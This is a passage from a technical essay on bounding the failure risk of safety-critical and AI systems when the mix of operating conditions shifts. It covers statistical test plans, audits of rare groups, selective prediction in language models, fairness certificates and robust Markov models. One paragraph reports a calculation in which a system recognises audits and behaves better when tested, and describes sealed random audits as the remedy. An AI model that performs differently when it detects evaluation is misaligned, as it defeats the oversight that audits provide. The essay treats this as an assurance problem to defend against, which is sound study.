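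Researchers have recently applied operational profiles to language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) recalculates the reliability of two models as the share of questions from one of two reasoning datasets varies from 10% to 90%, and finds that the mix affects one model much more than the other. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied three models that read the official hazard statements for a chemical and vote on the answer. They assumed that 20% of requests would concern substances with a single hazard statement and estimated a failure probability between 0.036 and 0.062. Letting that share vary from 5% to 35% widened the interval by almost half, mostly at the lower end. The upper end, which matters more for safety, rose only to about 0.067, because substances with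 several statements already made up 80% of the assumed requests.

### Assumptions behind a clean record

Failure-free testing rejects many systems that are safe enough. The taxi system satisfies the predicate with B limited to 12% and C to 4%, but it would pass all 3,476 tests only about 5% of the time. It would pass the 2,997 tests for the nominal mixture about 20% of the time, although its average risk under that mixture is about half the threshold. Failure-free testing is therefore practical mainly for systems much safer than the requirement. For other systems, testers can use bounds that allow some failures.

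After a failure, engineers are supposed to correct the system and start the tests again from zero. EDF Energy did this with a detector meant to raise an alarm when the strain on a component changes too fast. Kuball reports that the device missed some changes just beyond the alarm level because an undocumented feature rounded down one of its time settings. Engineers changed the configuration, ran a new set of tests and saw no failures. But repeated attempts weaken the guarantee. If a developer submits five unsafe versions in turn, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%.

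Independence is plausible for a protection system that returns to the same initial state after every demand, but less plausible for 120 taxi tests on one road during one snowstorm. Tunctürk and colleagues submitted nine substances ten times each, and the best of their models made no errors in the 90 runs. Ninety independent tests at the deployment mix would give a 95% bound of about 0.03. If repeated runs on the same substance add no information, there are only nine tests, and the bound is about 0.28. They acknowledge that the truth lies somewhere between these extremes. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a way to check how far doubt about independence should reduce confidence in a bound.

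The calculation also assumes a perfect oracle, the testers' term for whatever judges if a test has failed. If the oracle detects a failure in group g only with probability d_g, then n_g tests count as d_g n_g. An oracle that misses half the failures in snow doubles the number of snowy tests needed. Judging a reactor protection system is fairly easy, because every simulated accident should lead to a shutdown. Judging a monitor that makes a self-driving car brake is harder, because a safe outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how assessors can reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, but they don't model the uncertainty in those judgements. They also show that records which don't separate false alarms from missed hazards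 can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use the records conservatively.

The bound covers mixture shifts but not within-group shifts, and extra tests in a class don't help if they are unrepresentative of that class. The strain detector failed only for some changes close to the alarm level. If such changes had been rarer in the tests than in the plant, the device could have passed with a failure rate well above the bound, even if every class had the expected share. Software changes can also alter the group risks. Tunctürk and colleagues accessed two of their models through online services without specifying a dated version, so the providers could replace either model after the tests.

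## Confidence bounds for each group and what they cost

A plan that requires 3,000 tests with no failures would reject even group A, whose failure rate is a tenth of the threshold, about 26% of the time. A plan that allows a few failures needs more tests but rejects fewer good systems. The calculation for a single group is standard, and most of the difficulty and testing effort comes from having several groups.

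### Bounds that allow for failures

Suppose group C fails twice in 100 test trips. The observed rate is 2%, but the true rate could be higher and the result lucky. The exact upper bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is the failure rate q at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures in n tests equals α:

Σ_{i=0}^{k} (n choose i) q^i (1 − q)^(n−i) = α.

For k = 2, n = 100 and α = 0.05, the solution is about 0.0616. At that failure rate, the chances of zero, one and two failures are about 0.002, 0.011 and 0.037, which add up to 0.05. If the true rate were above 6.2%, two or fewer failures would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound holds for any number of tests, and with k = 0 it reduces to the bound for failure-free testing.

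To turn the bound into a pass-or-fail test, engineers choose how many failures to allow and run enough trips to keep the bound at or below τ. The table shows the options for τ = 0.001 and 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance that a group failing at 0.0001 passes | Chance that a group failing at 0.0005 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 92% | 31% |
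| 2 | 6,290 | 97% | 39% |
| 12 | 19,400 | over 99% | 82% |

Group A passes reliably as long as the test allows one or two failures. Group B fails half as often as the threshold allows, and needs about 19,400 tests for a good chance of passing. Engineers have to fix the number of tests and the number of allowed failures before they start. If they keep adding tests until the failure count looks good enough, an unsafe group has more than a 5% chance of passing.

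### From group bounds to a bound over W

Let U_g be the upper bound for group g. If all the bounds hold at once, then

R(w) ≤ Σ_g w_g U_g

for every mixture w. The highest value over W follows from the same filling procedure as before, with U_g in place of R_g. To make all three bounds hold together with 95% confidence, engineers can give each one a third of the 5% error. Suppose they test the taxi and every group fails exactly as often as expected.

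| Group | Tests | Failures | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00039 |
| B | 20,000 | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.00096 |
| C | 2,000 | 40 | 0.02 | 0.0278 |

At the nominal mixture, the combined bound is 0.00098, so the system just passes. If B can be up to 12% and C up to 4%, the bound rises to 0.00155 and the system fails, although its true worst case over those mixtures is 0.000944. Running ten times as many tests in every group, with the same observed rates, would only lower the bound to about 0.0011. The true risk is so close to the threshold that no realistic amount of testing could show that the system meets the threshold.

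More tests of C and A would help narrow the gap between 0.00155 and 0.000944. Uncertainty about C accounts for about half of it and uncertainty about A for another two fifths. A is the safest group, but it makes up 84% of the worst mixture, so a small error in its rate affects the total a good deal. Clear-weather trips are also much easier to arrange than snowy ones.

Adding the group bounds is cautious because it assumes that all three true rates are at their upper limits at once. When there are no failures, the joint bound of Bishop and Povyakalo is tighter. After n failure-free tests in each of three groups, it limits the average risk to about 3.0/n for any mixture, compared with about 4.1/n for the sum of separate bounds.

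### Which claims need a correction

Testing several groups gives chance several opportunities to produce a wrong result. Whether the assessor has to correct for this depends on the claim.

Suppose the assessor wants to claim only that every group meets the threshold, and will do so only if each group passes its own test at the full error level α. If the claim is false, at least one group has a risk above τ, and that group passes its test with probability at most α. The chance of making a false claim is at most α, however many groups there are and whether or not their tests are independent. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test, and it needs no correction for multiple testing.

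The same reasoning lets the assessor report one number for the worst group, the largest of the uncorrected bounds. This number is at least as high as the bound for the truly worst group, and that bound holds with probability at least 1 − α. So, with at least that probability, the largest bound is an upper bound on R_max and on the average risk under every mixture.

The predicate for a smaller W is also a claim that everything passes, in this case every corner of W. With B limited to 12% and C to 4%, W has four corners. An assessor who can draw random test trips at each corner mixture can test each corner at the full 5% level.

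The assessor needs to correct for multiple tests when reporting a separate bound for each group or picking out the groups that passed. Suppose five groups are all unsafe, just above the threshold, and the company asks to operate wherever it passes. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% error rate, at least one unsafe group passes about 23% of the time, the same as when a developer submits five unsafe versions in turn. The Bonferroni correction divides the error level by the number of groups. Testing each of the five groups at 1% keeps the chance of any error to at most 5%, even if the tests are dependent.

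For five groups, with τ = 0.001 and no failures, the two kinds of claim cost the following.

| Claim | Error level per group | Tests per group | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five groups pass | 5% | 2,996 | 14,980 |
| A bound for each group, or a choice of groups | 1% | 4,606 | 23,030 |

The correction adds 54% to the number of tests. This increase grows slowly with the number of groups, because the number of tests depends on the logarithm of the error level. With fifty groups, each would need 6,908 tests, 2.3 times the uncorrected figure. When testers have a fixed set of results, the correction widens the bounds instead. For two failures in 100 trips, moving from 95% to 99% confidence raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 6.2% to 8.1%.

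The groups don't need equal shares of the error. deVadoss proposes letting a firm divide a fixed error level among its deployments as it likes, and a company can divide the error among groups in the same way. If snowy tests are expensive, the company could give snow 3% and the other four groups 0.5% each. Snow would then need 3,507 tests instead of 4,606, and each of the other groups would need 5,299. The company must choose the division before seeing the results.

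The intersection–union test makes it harder for a safe system to pass, because every group must pass. If each of five safe groups has an 80% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, all five pass only about a third of the time. For an 80% chance overall, each group needs about a 96% chance, which requires more tests per group.

A company that drops a group because it failed and then claims that "all remaining groups pass" has selected the groups using the test results, so it needs the correction. The same applies to the taxi that refuses to drive in snow, if the company added that rule after seeing the results. If the company had excluded snow before testing, it could test the other groups at the full level.

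### What a rare group costs

deVadoss calculates how badly an audit of the average can miss a small group. In the example, the threshold is 5%, most cases fail 2% of the time and one group fails 15% of the time. The audit uses the exact bound at 97.5% confidence, so a sample of 400 cases may contain at most 11 failures.

| Group's share | Average failure rate | Chance of passing, 400 cases | Chance of passing, 1,600 cases | Cases needed to certify such a group |
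|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 0.849 | 1.000 | 31,200 |
| 5% | 2.7% | 0.628 | 0.998 | 6,240 |
| 10% | 3.3% | 0.330 | 0.910 | 3,120 |
| 20% | 4.6% | 0.042 | 0.090 | 1,560 |

When the group makes up 1% of cases, the system passes a 400-case audit with probability 0.849, even though the group's failure rate is three times the threshold. With 1,600 cases, the system is almost certain to pass. This result is correct for the average failure rate, which is below 5%. A larger sample measures that average more precisely but still includes very few cases from the group.

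The last column shows how many cases a separate guarantee requires. To have at least an 80% chance of certifying a group that fails 2% of the time, the auditor needs 312 cases from that group and can allow up to eight failures. If the audit samples cases in proportion to their share of traffic, a group with share m makes up about a fraction m of the sample, so the audit needs 312/m cases in total, or 31,200 for a share of 1%. A sample of that size would still contain fewer than 312 cases from the group about half the time, so the auditor would need about 34,200 to be 95% sure of getting enough.

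An audit of 400 cases would include about 40 from a group with a 10% share. If none of them failed, the group's failure rate would be below about 8.8% with 97.5% confidence. This is some evidence, so deVadoss's conclusion that such an audit provides none for groups with shares of up to 10% is slightly too strong. Certifying the group at 5%, however, would take at least 72 cases without a failure.

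Stratified sampling, which draws a chosen number of cases from each group, avoids most of this extra sampling. The auditor can take 312 cases directly from the rare group and 400 from general traffic, for a total of 712 instead of 31,200. The combined sample no longer resembles the traffic, so its overall failure rate is a poor estimate of the failure rate in traffic. The auditor has to calculate a bound for each group and weight the bounds by the shares in W.

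How much work stratification saves an auditor depends on where the cases come from. In a simulator or on a test track, engineers can create 312 snowy trips without driving the other 30,888. With live traffic, they must wait for about 31,200 trips before 312 are snowy, but they only have to judge those 312. If an expert takes an hour to check an outcome and identifying the weather takes a second, stratification still saves nearly all the work. deVadoss keeps the factor of 1/m even for stratified audits, which describes the waiting time but not the number of outcomes to judge.

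A system might recognise specially created tests and behave better on them than on live traffic. In deVadoss's calculations, a system fails 6% of the time in use but cuts its failure rate by 60% whenever it recognises an audit. If it recognises every test, an audit of 400 cases wrongly certifies it with probability 0.743. The proposed remedy is a sealed audit, in which the auditor secretly selects random cases from live traffic, publishes a cryptographic commitment to the selection before the cases arrive, and judges the outcomes afterwards. Because the system can't identify the audited cases, the probability of wrongly certifying it falls to 0.002.

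An auditor can combine the two methods by secretly selecting a larger fraction of the cases in rare groups. The fraction has to stay well below one. Otherwise, a system could infer that every snowy trip is part of the audit and drive less carefully once the audit ends. Selecting only some of the rare cases makes the wait for enough of them even longer.

### Group thresholds for language models

In an experiment with language models, the confidence bounds led to more unanswered questions instead of extra tests. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, studied models that answer a question only if their uncertainty score is below a threshold. They wanted at most 10% of the answers to be wrong, with 95% confidence, and set the threshold by applying the exact bound to results on questions with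 known answers.

The experiment compared a single threshold for all questions with a separate one for each level of difficulty. It used Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 science questions with four options each, which were divided into easy, medium and hard. The data for setting the thresholds contained equal shares of the three groups, while the test data contained 17% easy, 33% medium and 50% hard questions. Each of the 500 trials used a random split of the data to check whether the overall error rate exceeded 10%.

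Salem and colleagues first defined difficulty by each model's own uncertainty score, so a shift towards hard questions was automatically a shift towards high scores. To check whether this explained the result, they repeated the experiment with difficulty defined by another model's score. The table gives the share of trials that exceeded the limit.

| Model | One threshold | Separate thresholds | One threshold, other model's difficulty | Separate thresholds, other model's difficulty |
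|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% | 39% | 7% |

The single threshold broke the limit far more often than the permitted 5% under both definitions. Separate thresholds worked for Qwen and Llama but not for Gemma, whose scores distinguish poorly between correct and wrong answers.

Even without a shift, the single threshold broke the limit in 9% to 11% of trials. A likely cause is selection, since Salem and colleagues' method tests 100 candidate thresholds, each at the full error level, and keeps the most permissive one that passes. They attribute the violations to the small amount of data, about 586 questions per trial, but that is a less likely cause because the exact bound is valid at any sample size. Random variation in the test questions probably adds some violations too. Testing the candidates from strictest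 to most permissive and stopping at the first failure would solve the selection problem, by the same argument as for the intersection–union test, because an unsafe threshold could be chosen only if the first unsafe candidate passed its own test.

Their main method arranges the groups in a hierarchy, with all questions at the top, subjects below and levels of difficulty at the bottom. ARC Challenge has only one subject, so the hierarchy has five nodes, and the Bonferroni correction gives each node an error level of 1%. The method first checks a question against the threshold for its most specific group. If the question doesn't pass, the method tries the broader groups in turn, and the model declines to answer if the question fails every threshold.

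On test data with no shift, this method never broke the limit for Qwen or Llama in 500 trials, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%. Compared with a single threshold, it reduced the share of questions answered from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama. The Bonferroni correction caused less than a third of Qwen's drop, and the method had no violations without it either. Most of the rest comes from the broader thresholds, which Salem and colleagues set using only the questions that the specific thresholds had rejected.

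Much of the improvement in safety comes from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues made a single threshold strict enough to allow only as many answers as the hierarchical method, it protected the worst group about as well in five of six comparisons. But setting that threshold required knowing how many questions the hierarchical method would answer, which a developer using only a single threshold would not know.

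The hierarchy also makes the guarantee depend partly on the mix again. When the specific thresholds reject a question, a broader one may still accept it, and the guarantee for that broader threshold covers the average over all the questions that reach it. If a larger share of those questions are hard than in the calibration data, their error rate can exceed 10%. Using separate thresholds without the fallback keeps the guarantee for every mixture, but groups with too little data then get no answers.

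On MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with ten options per question, the method was of little use. Qwen and Gemma got more than 56% of the questions wrong and could answer almost none within the limit. Llama answered about 2.7% of the questions, compared with 9.1% for a single threshold, and its worst group still exceeded the limit by 1.4 percentage points on average. This test had many more groups, and dropping the Bonferroni correction raised the violation rate from 0.6% to 14.0%, although the models answered too few questions to be usable in either case.

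A model that declines every question in a group makes no errors there, so it satisfies the error limit without being useful. Salem and colleagues recommend monitoring how often each group gets an answer as well as how often the answers are wrong. Otherwise a developer could report that every group is safe while one gets almost no answers.

### Guarantees for a range of shares

Fairness research has similar guarantees for groups that are usually defined by attributes such as sex or race. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) call a change in the shares of these groups "demographic shift" in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*. A typical fairness requirement limits the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, such as approved loans.

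*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents Shifty, a method that trains a classifier and certifies it for a new population. The user specifies the fairness requirement and a confidence level. Shifty trains a candidate on one part of the data and uses the rest for a safety test, which calculates an upper bound on how unfair the candidate would be after the shift. The user can give each group's share of the new population exactly or as an interval. With intervals, the bound has to hold for every combination of shares they allow, as the mixture-robust predicate has to hold throughout W.

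If the candidate fails the test, Shifty returns no solution. This option makes the guarantee possible, since there may be too little data, or the requirement may be too strict, for any classifier to pass. The test uses separate data for the same reason that selected groups need a correction. Training picks the candidate that looks best on the training data, so its performance there is likely to overstate its true performance.

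A developer who gets no solution will probably change something and try again, and repeated attempts weaken the guarantee, as they do in failure-free testing. deVadoss simulated a system that applies for certification 24 times, with a 30% chance each time that its failure rate is exactly at the threshold and it should not pass. Testing at the same 5% error level each time approved 94% of the acceptable versions but produced at least one false certificate in 23% of the simulations. Halving the error level at each attempt produced one in only 1% of the simulations, but approved only 21% of the acceptable versions. A third rule, which restores some of the allowed error after each certificate, approved 92%. However, it roughly limits the proportion of certificates that are false rather than the chance of issuing any, and at least one false certificate occurred in 34% of the simulations. If one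 bad certificate could cause a disaster, the regulator needs a rule like halving, even though it approves far fewer acceptable versions.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object in *Input-agnostic Certified Group Fairness via Gaussian Parameter Smoothing* that Shifty's user has to know the new group shares or limits on them. Their certificate needs neither, and guarantees that a shared classifier's output is close to that of the best classifier for each group, after averaging both over random changes to their parameters. Like a limit on regret, this guarantee does not limit harm.

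Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, give a guarantee that holds over a range of group shares and doesn't require estimating which share will occur. They consider two groups with rates of favourable decisions r₀ and r₁. The overall rate, like the average risk, is a weighted average, so it changes linearly from r₀ to r₁ as the second group's share π grows from 0 to 1. The slope, r₁ − r₀, is the usual measure of unfairness between the groups. A small slope keeps the overall rate stable as π changes but doesn't determine its level, so Taturyan and colleagues also require the rate to stay near a chosen target t.

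Their method trains several classifiers on data reweighted to different values of π, and then mixes them. It chooses the mixing weights to make the error as low as possible while keeping the average squared distance from t, over a range of shares, below a limit δ. Apart from sampling error, the overall rate at share π then differs from t by at most

√δ × (1 + |π − μ|/s),

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the shares used in training. If these shares are spread evenly over a range, the factor in brackets is 1 in the middle and 1 + √3, or about 2.7, at either end. With √δ = 0.01, the rate stays within 1 percentage point of the target at the middle of the range and within 2.7 points at the ends.

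Shifty also covers a range when the user supplies intervals. The main difference is that Taturyan and colleagues control the level of the rate as well as the gap between groups. Their theorem covers rates of favourable decisions, either among everyone or among people who deserve one. A failure rate is also a weighted sum of group rates, so a similar argument might work for it, with a target well below τ.

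In Taturyan and colleagues' experiments on income and criminal-justice data, their method kept the rate closer to the target than the alternatives did. On one income task, it lost more accuracy than the alternatives when the fairness requirement was strict. They also trained classifiers on census data from California and tested them in eleven other states. Their method again stayed closest to the target in every state, but the rate still varied with the state's racial composition. They explain that the theorem assumes only the groups' shares change, while the states also differ in other ways.

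## Proving the bound in a formal model with uncertain weights

Tests bound each group's risk only at some level of confidence. If engineers have a mathematical model of how failures occur, they can calculate the group risks and prove a bound on the average. That bound is as reliable as the model. In the model, the weights can take any value allowed by W. The difficulty of the proof depends mainly on whether the model draws the group once or at every step.

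### One draw at the start

A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. In a chain for the taxi, the first step can lead to a clear, rainy or snowy trip with probabilities w_A, w_B and w_C. The later steps describe the trip, which ends in either harm or safe arrival. In snow, for example, the taxi might lose its grip on 10% of trips and fail to recover on a fifth of those, which gives R_C = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

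The weights appear only in the first step, so the probability of harm is Σ_g w_g R_g, where R_g is the probability of reaching harm from group g's first state. A model checker, a program that calculates such probabilities, finds each R_g by solving linear equations. If every R_g is at most τ, the worst-group predicate holds. If W is a smaller set defined by linear inequalities, linear programming finds the worst mixture. The same method works for expected damage, but not for tail averages and other measures that aren't linear in w.

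In the model, the weather stays the same for the whole trip. If snow can start halfway, engineers can add a group for such trips or have the model redraw the weather at each step.

### A draw at every step

Repeated draws cause no difficulty when the harm at each step depends only on that step's group. Suppose the requirement limits the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 trips, with the weather drawn separately for each trip. That chance is 1 − (1 − R(w))^1000, so it is highest for the mixture w with the highest average risk R(w). With B limited to 12% and C to 4%, the highest average risk is 0.000944, and the chance of at least one failure is about 61%. An adversary who could pick a new mixture before every trip would gain nothing, because the same mixture is worst for every trip.

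Harm that depends on a combination of groups is different. Suppose an assistant handles two types of request and carries its settings over from one request to the next. It does harm only if two successive requests differ in type. Let w be the share of type 1 requests, and consider a session of two requests.

- If all requests are of one type, the probability of harm is zero.
- If w is the same for both requests and the draws are independent, the probability is w(1 − w) + (1 − w)w = 2w(1 − w), which is at most 0.5.
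- If an adversary can choose w again before the second request, the probability can reach 1. The adversary sets w to 1 for the first request and to 0 for the second.

The system passes the check on each group at any threshold, but with an equal mix it causes harm in half of all sessions. The bound of 0.5 is appropriate if the requests come independently from a large crowd whose mix is unknown but constant. If one attacker writes both requests, the appropriate bound is 1.

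Engineers can't determine which case they have from the share of each request type in a usage log. If the two types each make up half of all requests, every session does harm when every user alternates between them, but none does when each user always sends the same type. Engineers therefore also need to record how often one type follows the other.

### Fixed weights and weights chosen afresh

The general theory of this distinction comes from work on robust Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is a Markov chain in which an agent chooses an action in each state. The robust version replaces the exact transition probabilities with a set of possible ones. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a game in which the agent tries to maximise a reward and an adversary called nature picks probabilities from the set to minimise it. When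 engineers verify a finished system, the agent's choices are already fixed, so only nature still chooses.

The set is rectangular if nature's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in the others. In the assistant's model, w governs three states: the start, the state after a request of type 1, and the state after a request of type 2. A fixed but unknown w has to be the same in all three, so the set isn't rectangular. If w could instead be chosen separately in each state, the set would be rectangular, and the worst case would rise from 0.5 to 1.

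Nature can fix all three shares in advance and still reach 1, because no state occurs twice in the session. For processes that return to earlier states, Suilen and colleagues distinguish static uncertainty, where nature must repeat its earlier choice, from dynamic uncertainty, where it can choose again. They cite a proof by Iyengar that static and dynamic uncertainty give the same worst-case value if the uncertainty set is rectangular across both states and actions and both players base their choices only on the current state. Under those conditions, a bound for static weights also covers weights that change over time.

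A rectangular model is always safe to use for fixed weights, because it includes the case where the weights are the same in every state. It can be far too pessimistic when the worst mixture differs from state to state, for example when the worst request after type 1 is type 2 and the worst request after type 2 is type 1. In the taxi example, the same mixture is worst before every trip, so the rectangular model doesn't loosen the bound.

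Accepting this pessimism makes computation easier. For convex sets and discounted rewards, evaluating a policy takes polynomial time if the set is rectangular, but is NP-hard in general if it isn't. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which relaxing rectangularity gives less conservative results but makes the problems harder.

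The worst-case expected reward also depends on what nature can observe. In an example by Suilen and colleagues, one unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9 affects both of the agent's actions, in opposite directions. Nature can reduce the expected reward to 55 if it sees the action before choosing the probability, but only to 75 if it doesn't. An attacker who can find out which safeguard is running before writing a request has a similar advantage.

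### Intervals on each transition

The simplest rectangular model is the interval Markov decision process, which gives every transition probability a lower and an upper limit. The model checker works backwards from harm, and in each state it applies the filling procedure for limits on shares, starting with the most dangerous next states. The L₁ version instead limits how far each state's whole transition distribution can move, as a total variation set does for a mixture.

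For the assistant, suppose type 2 is rare and never makes up more than 4% of requests. After a request of type 2, the next one can be of type 1 with certainty, so the probability of harm can be 1. After a request of type 1, it can be at most 0.04. The worst case for the session is

0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0784.

With a fixed w, the worst case is 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0768. The rectangular model is only slightly more pessimistic here, whereas it was more pessimistic by a factor of two when w could take any value. Good evidence for a narrow W therefore also reduces the simpler model's excess pessimism.

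The 4% limit has to hold after each kind of previous request. An overall share of at most 4% doesn't guarantee this, because type 2 requests may cluster or always follow a particular kind of request. Taking intervals from overall shares could therefore make the bound too low.

Engineers can also obtain the intervals from data. Suilen and colleagues describe methods that put a confidence interval around each estimated transition probability and then calculate the worst case over all probabilities within those intervals. The bound holds with the joint confidence of the intervals, as does the sum of group bounds in testing.

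### Weights as symbols

To keep w the same throughout, engineers can leave it in the model as a symbol, which gives a parametric Markov chain, whose transition probabilities are formulas. The probability of harm is then also a formula, here 2w(1 − w). In larger models this formula can be very long and hard to maximize. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) defines region verification as the task of deciding whether a requirement holds for every parameter value in a region, where a region is a product of intervals.

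The limits on B and C in the taxi example form such a region, with A's share written as 1 − b − c. A minimum of 88% for A would limit the sum b + c, not each parameter separately, so it doesn't fit this form. Engineers can leave out that minimum and accept a slightly higher bound.

*Finding an ε-close Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2023) credits parameter lifting, an approximate method for region verification, to Quatmann and colleagues (2016). *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) explains that the method first gives each state its own copy of any parameter that appears in several states. It then replaces each copy with a choice between the ends of its interval, so an ordinary model checker can find the worst combination of choices. Because the copies can take different values, the answer may be too high but never too low. If a weight appears only in the first step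 of the chain, it needs no separate copies and the answer is exact.

According to *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019), lifting requires the formulas to be linear in each parameter separately and the region to be closed and rectangular in the geometric sense. The paper also states that many verification procedures require every transition to remain possible throughout the region, though this makes no difference in a session of two requests.

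For the assistant, lifting over all values of w gives 1, the same as the rectangular model. Splitting the range in half gives a better bound. If w lies between 0 and 0.5, the session can start with type 1 with probability at most 0.5. The probability of harm is then at most 1 after type 1 and at most 0.5 after type 2, so the bound is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

The other half gives the same result by symmetry. Further splitting brings the bound closer to the true maximum of 0.5.

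| Number of intervals | Width of each | Highest bound over all intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.5625 |

Each time the width halves, so does the excess over 0.5. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026), which applies lifting to systems whose events occur at random times, also notes that the error shrinks as an interval narrows.

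A verifier only has to split the intervals that fail. To prove a limit of 0.6 in the example, it needs 11 checks and finishes with six intervals, four of them around the middle, where the risk is highest. It can never prove a limit of exactly 0.5 this way, because the bound on any interval containing w = 0.5 exceeds 0.5. With many parameters, the number of pieces can grow very quickly. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* develops finer approximations and combines them with repeated refinement.

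### A list of possible mixes

If the operator has a short list of plausible mixes, such as one for each month, a multiple-environment Markov decision process is a natural model. It consists of several processes, called environments, with the same states, actions and rewards but different transition probabilities. Any one of them may apply, but it stays the same for the whole run. For a finished system, engineers can run a model checker once for each environment.

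The list must include every blend that could occur within a single run. If the risk is an average failure rate, checking twelve monthly mixtures also covers every blend of them, but this is not true for the assistant. If one month has only type 1 requests and another has only type 2, both months have zero risk, but a session drawn from an equal blend has a risk of 0.5. The monthly bound still covers a whole year if each session uses only one month's mix.

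In that case, the month acts as a group does in the first model, where one draw at the start settled everything. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) uses such an equivalence, replacing the choice of environment with a choice of starting state. POMDPs are decision processes in which the agent can't observe the state directly. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) treats environments as the worst-group predicate treats groups, defining a policy's value as its lowest value in any environment without assigning probabilities to the environments.

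The worst case depends on how each environment measures outcomes. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) gives the example of several experts who each define an environment. If one expert uses much larger rewards than the others, that expert's environment may dominate the choice of policy. Engineers should therefore put all environments on a common scale of harm before comparing them.

These models are most useful when the system's policy has not yet been fixed, because the system can learn which environment it is in. A taxi that has met snow on several of its first trips could drive more cautiously for the rest of the month. Optimal policies may therefore depend on the whole history and may have to randomise, which makes them hard to find. According to Suilen and colleagues, *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) showed that, for two environments, whether certain goals can be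 met with probability one can be decided in polynomial time. When the number of environments is unrestricted, even deciding whether the agent can reach a target with probability one is PSPACE-complete, while the same question is EXPTIME-complete for POMDPs in general.

If some environments are much more likely than others, treating them all alike may be too cautious. Suilen and colleagues give the example of a drone whose risk depends on the weather. Engineers can use historical records to estimate a distribution over weather conditions and ask for a guarantee that covers 99% of it. Some methods work directly from samples of past conditions and give a statistical guarantee for the next sample. For the taxi's monthly mixes, this guarantee would require next month's mix to come from the same distribution as the past ones, which fails when the company opens in a new town. If the drone can't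 observe the weather before choosing its policy, a single policy has to work in all the conditions.

According to Suilen and colleagues, the model checkers PRISM and Storm both supported basic interval models in late 2024. PRISM offered users more help in writing them, while Storm had better support for parametric models. A newer tool, IntervalMDP.jl, was written in Julia. General-purpose support was still limited, and Suilen and colleagues called for extensions, including L₁ models.

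### Nondeterminism in place of a model of people

Dalrymple and colleagues propose using nondeterminism to leave human behaviour open in the world model. The model specifies a set of possible behaviours for each person, which may be random, and the verifier has to show that the safety specification holds for every combination of these behaviours. Engineers can combine this weak model of people with much more exact models of sensors and other engineered parts.

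How conservative the proof is depends on which behaviours the set includes. The worst case is 0.5 if each of the assistant's users can have any fixed mix of request types and draws requests from it independently, but it rises to 1 if a user's second request can depend on the first.

If every taxi customer may travel in any weather, one possible profile has all of them travelling in snow, so the system must meet the worst-group predicate. To limit snowy trips to 4% across all customers, modellers have to constrain the profile as a whole, and one customer's behaviour then restricts what the others can do. Calculating the average failure rate is still a linear programme when the model makes one draw per trip. In models with a draw at every step, the limit brings back the difficulties of non-rectangular sets.

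### Certificates for neural networks when shares change

The models so far need known transition probabilities, or at least limits on them. We usually can't write down a chain of states that leads to an error in a neural network that classifies people or images. Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, treat the network as a black box. Their certificate is an upper bound on its expected loss for every test distribution that is within a given distance of the training distribution and meets a fairness condition.

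They divide the data into subpopulations by a sensitive attribute s, such as sex, and by the correct label y. In the simpler version, only the shares of these subpopulations change. The method measures the change by the Hellinger distance ρ, which for old shares p and new shares q satisfies

ρ² = 1 − Σ √(p_{s,y} q_{s,y}).

This formula reduces a condition on whole distributions to a condition on the shares of a few groups. In the running example, the average failure rate reaches the threshold at a Hellinger distance of about 0.048. At a distance of 0.1, group C could grow from 2% to nearly 8% of cases.

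The fairness condition requires each label to be equally common in every group. The share of a subpopulation is then a product q_{s,y} = k_s r_y, where k_s is the share of the group and r_y is the share of the label. With E_{s,y} as the network's mean loss in each subpopulation, the certificate is the maximum of

Σ_s Σ_y k_s r_y E_{s,y}

over all shares that satisfy the distance limit. With limited data, Kang and colleagues replace the mean losses with upper confidence bounds and the original shares with intervals. The method never looks inside the network, so it also works for very large ones.

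Their proof that this problem is convex contains an error. It treats the objective as linear, but the objective multiplies k_s by r_y, so it can have several local maxima. Suppose there are two groups and two labels, with losses of 1 and 0.8 in two opposite subpopulations and none in the others. The total is

kr + 0.8(1 − k)(1 − r).

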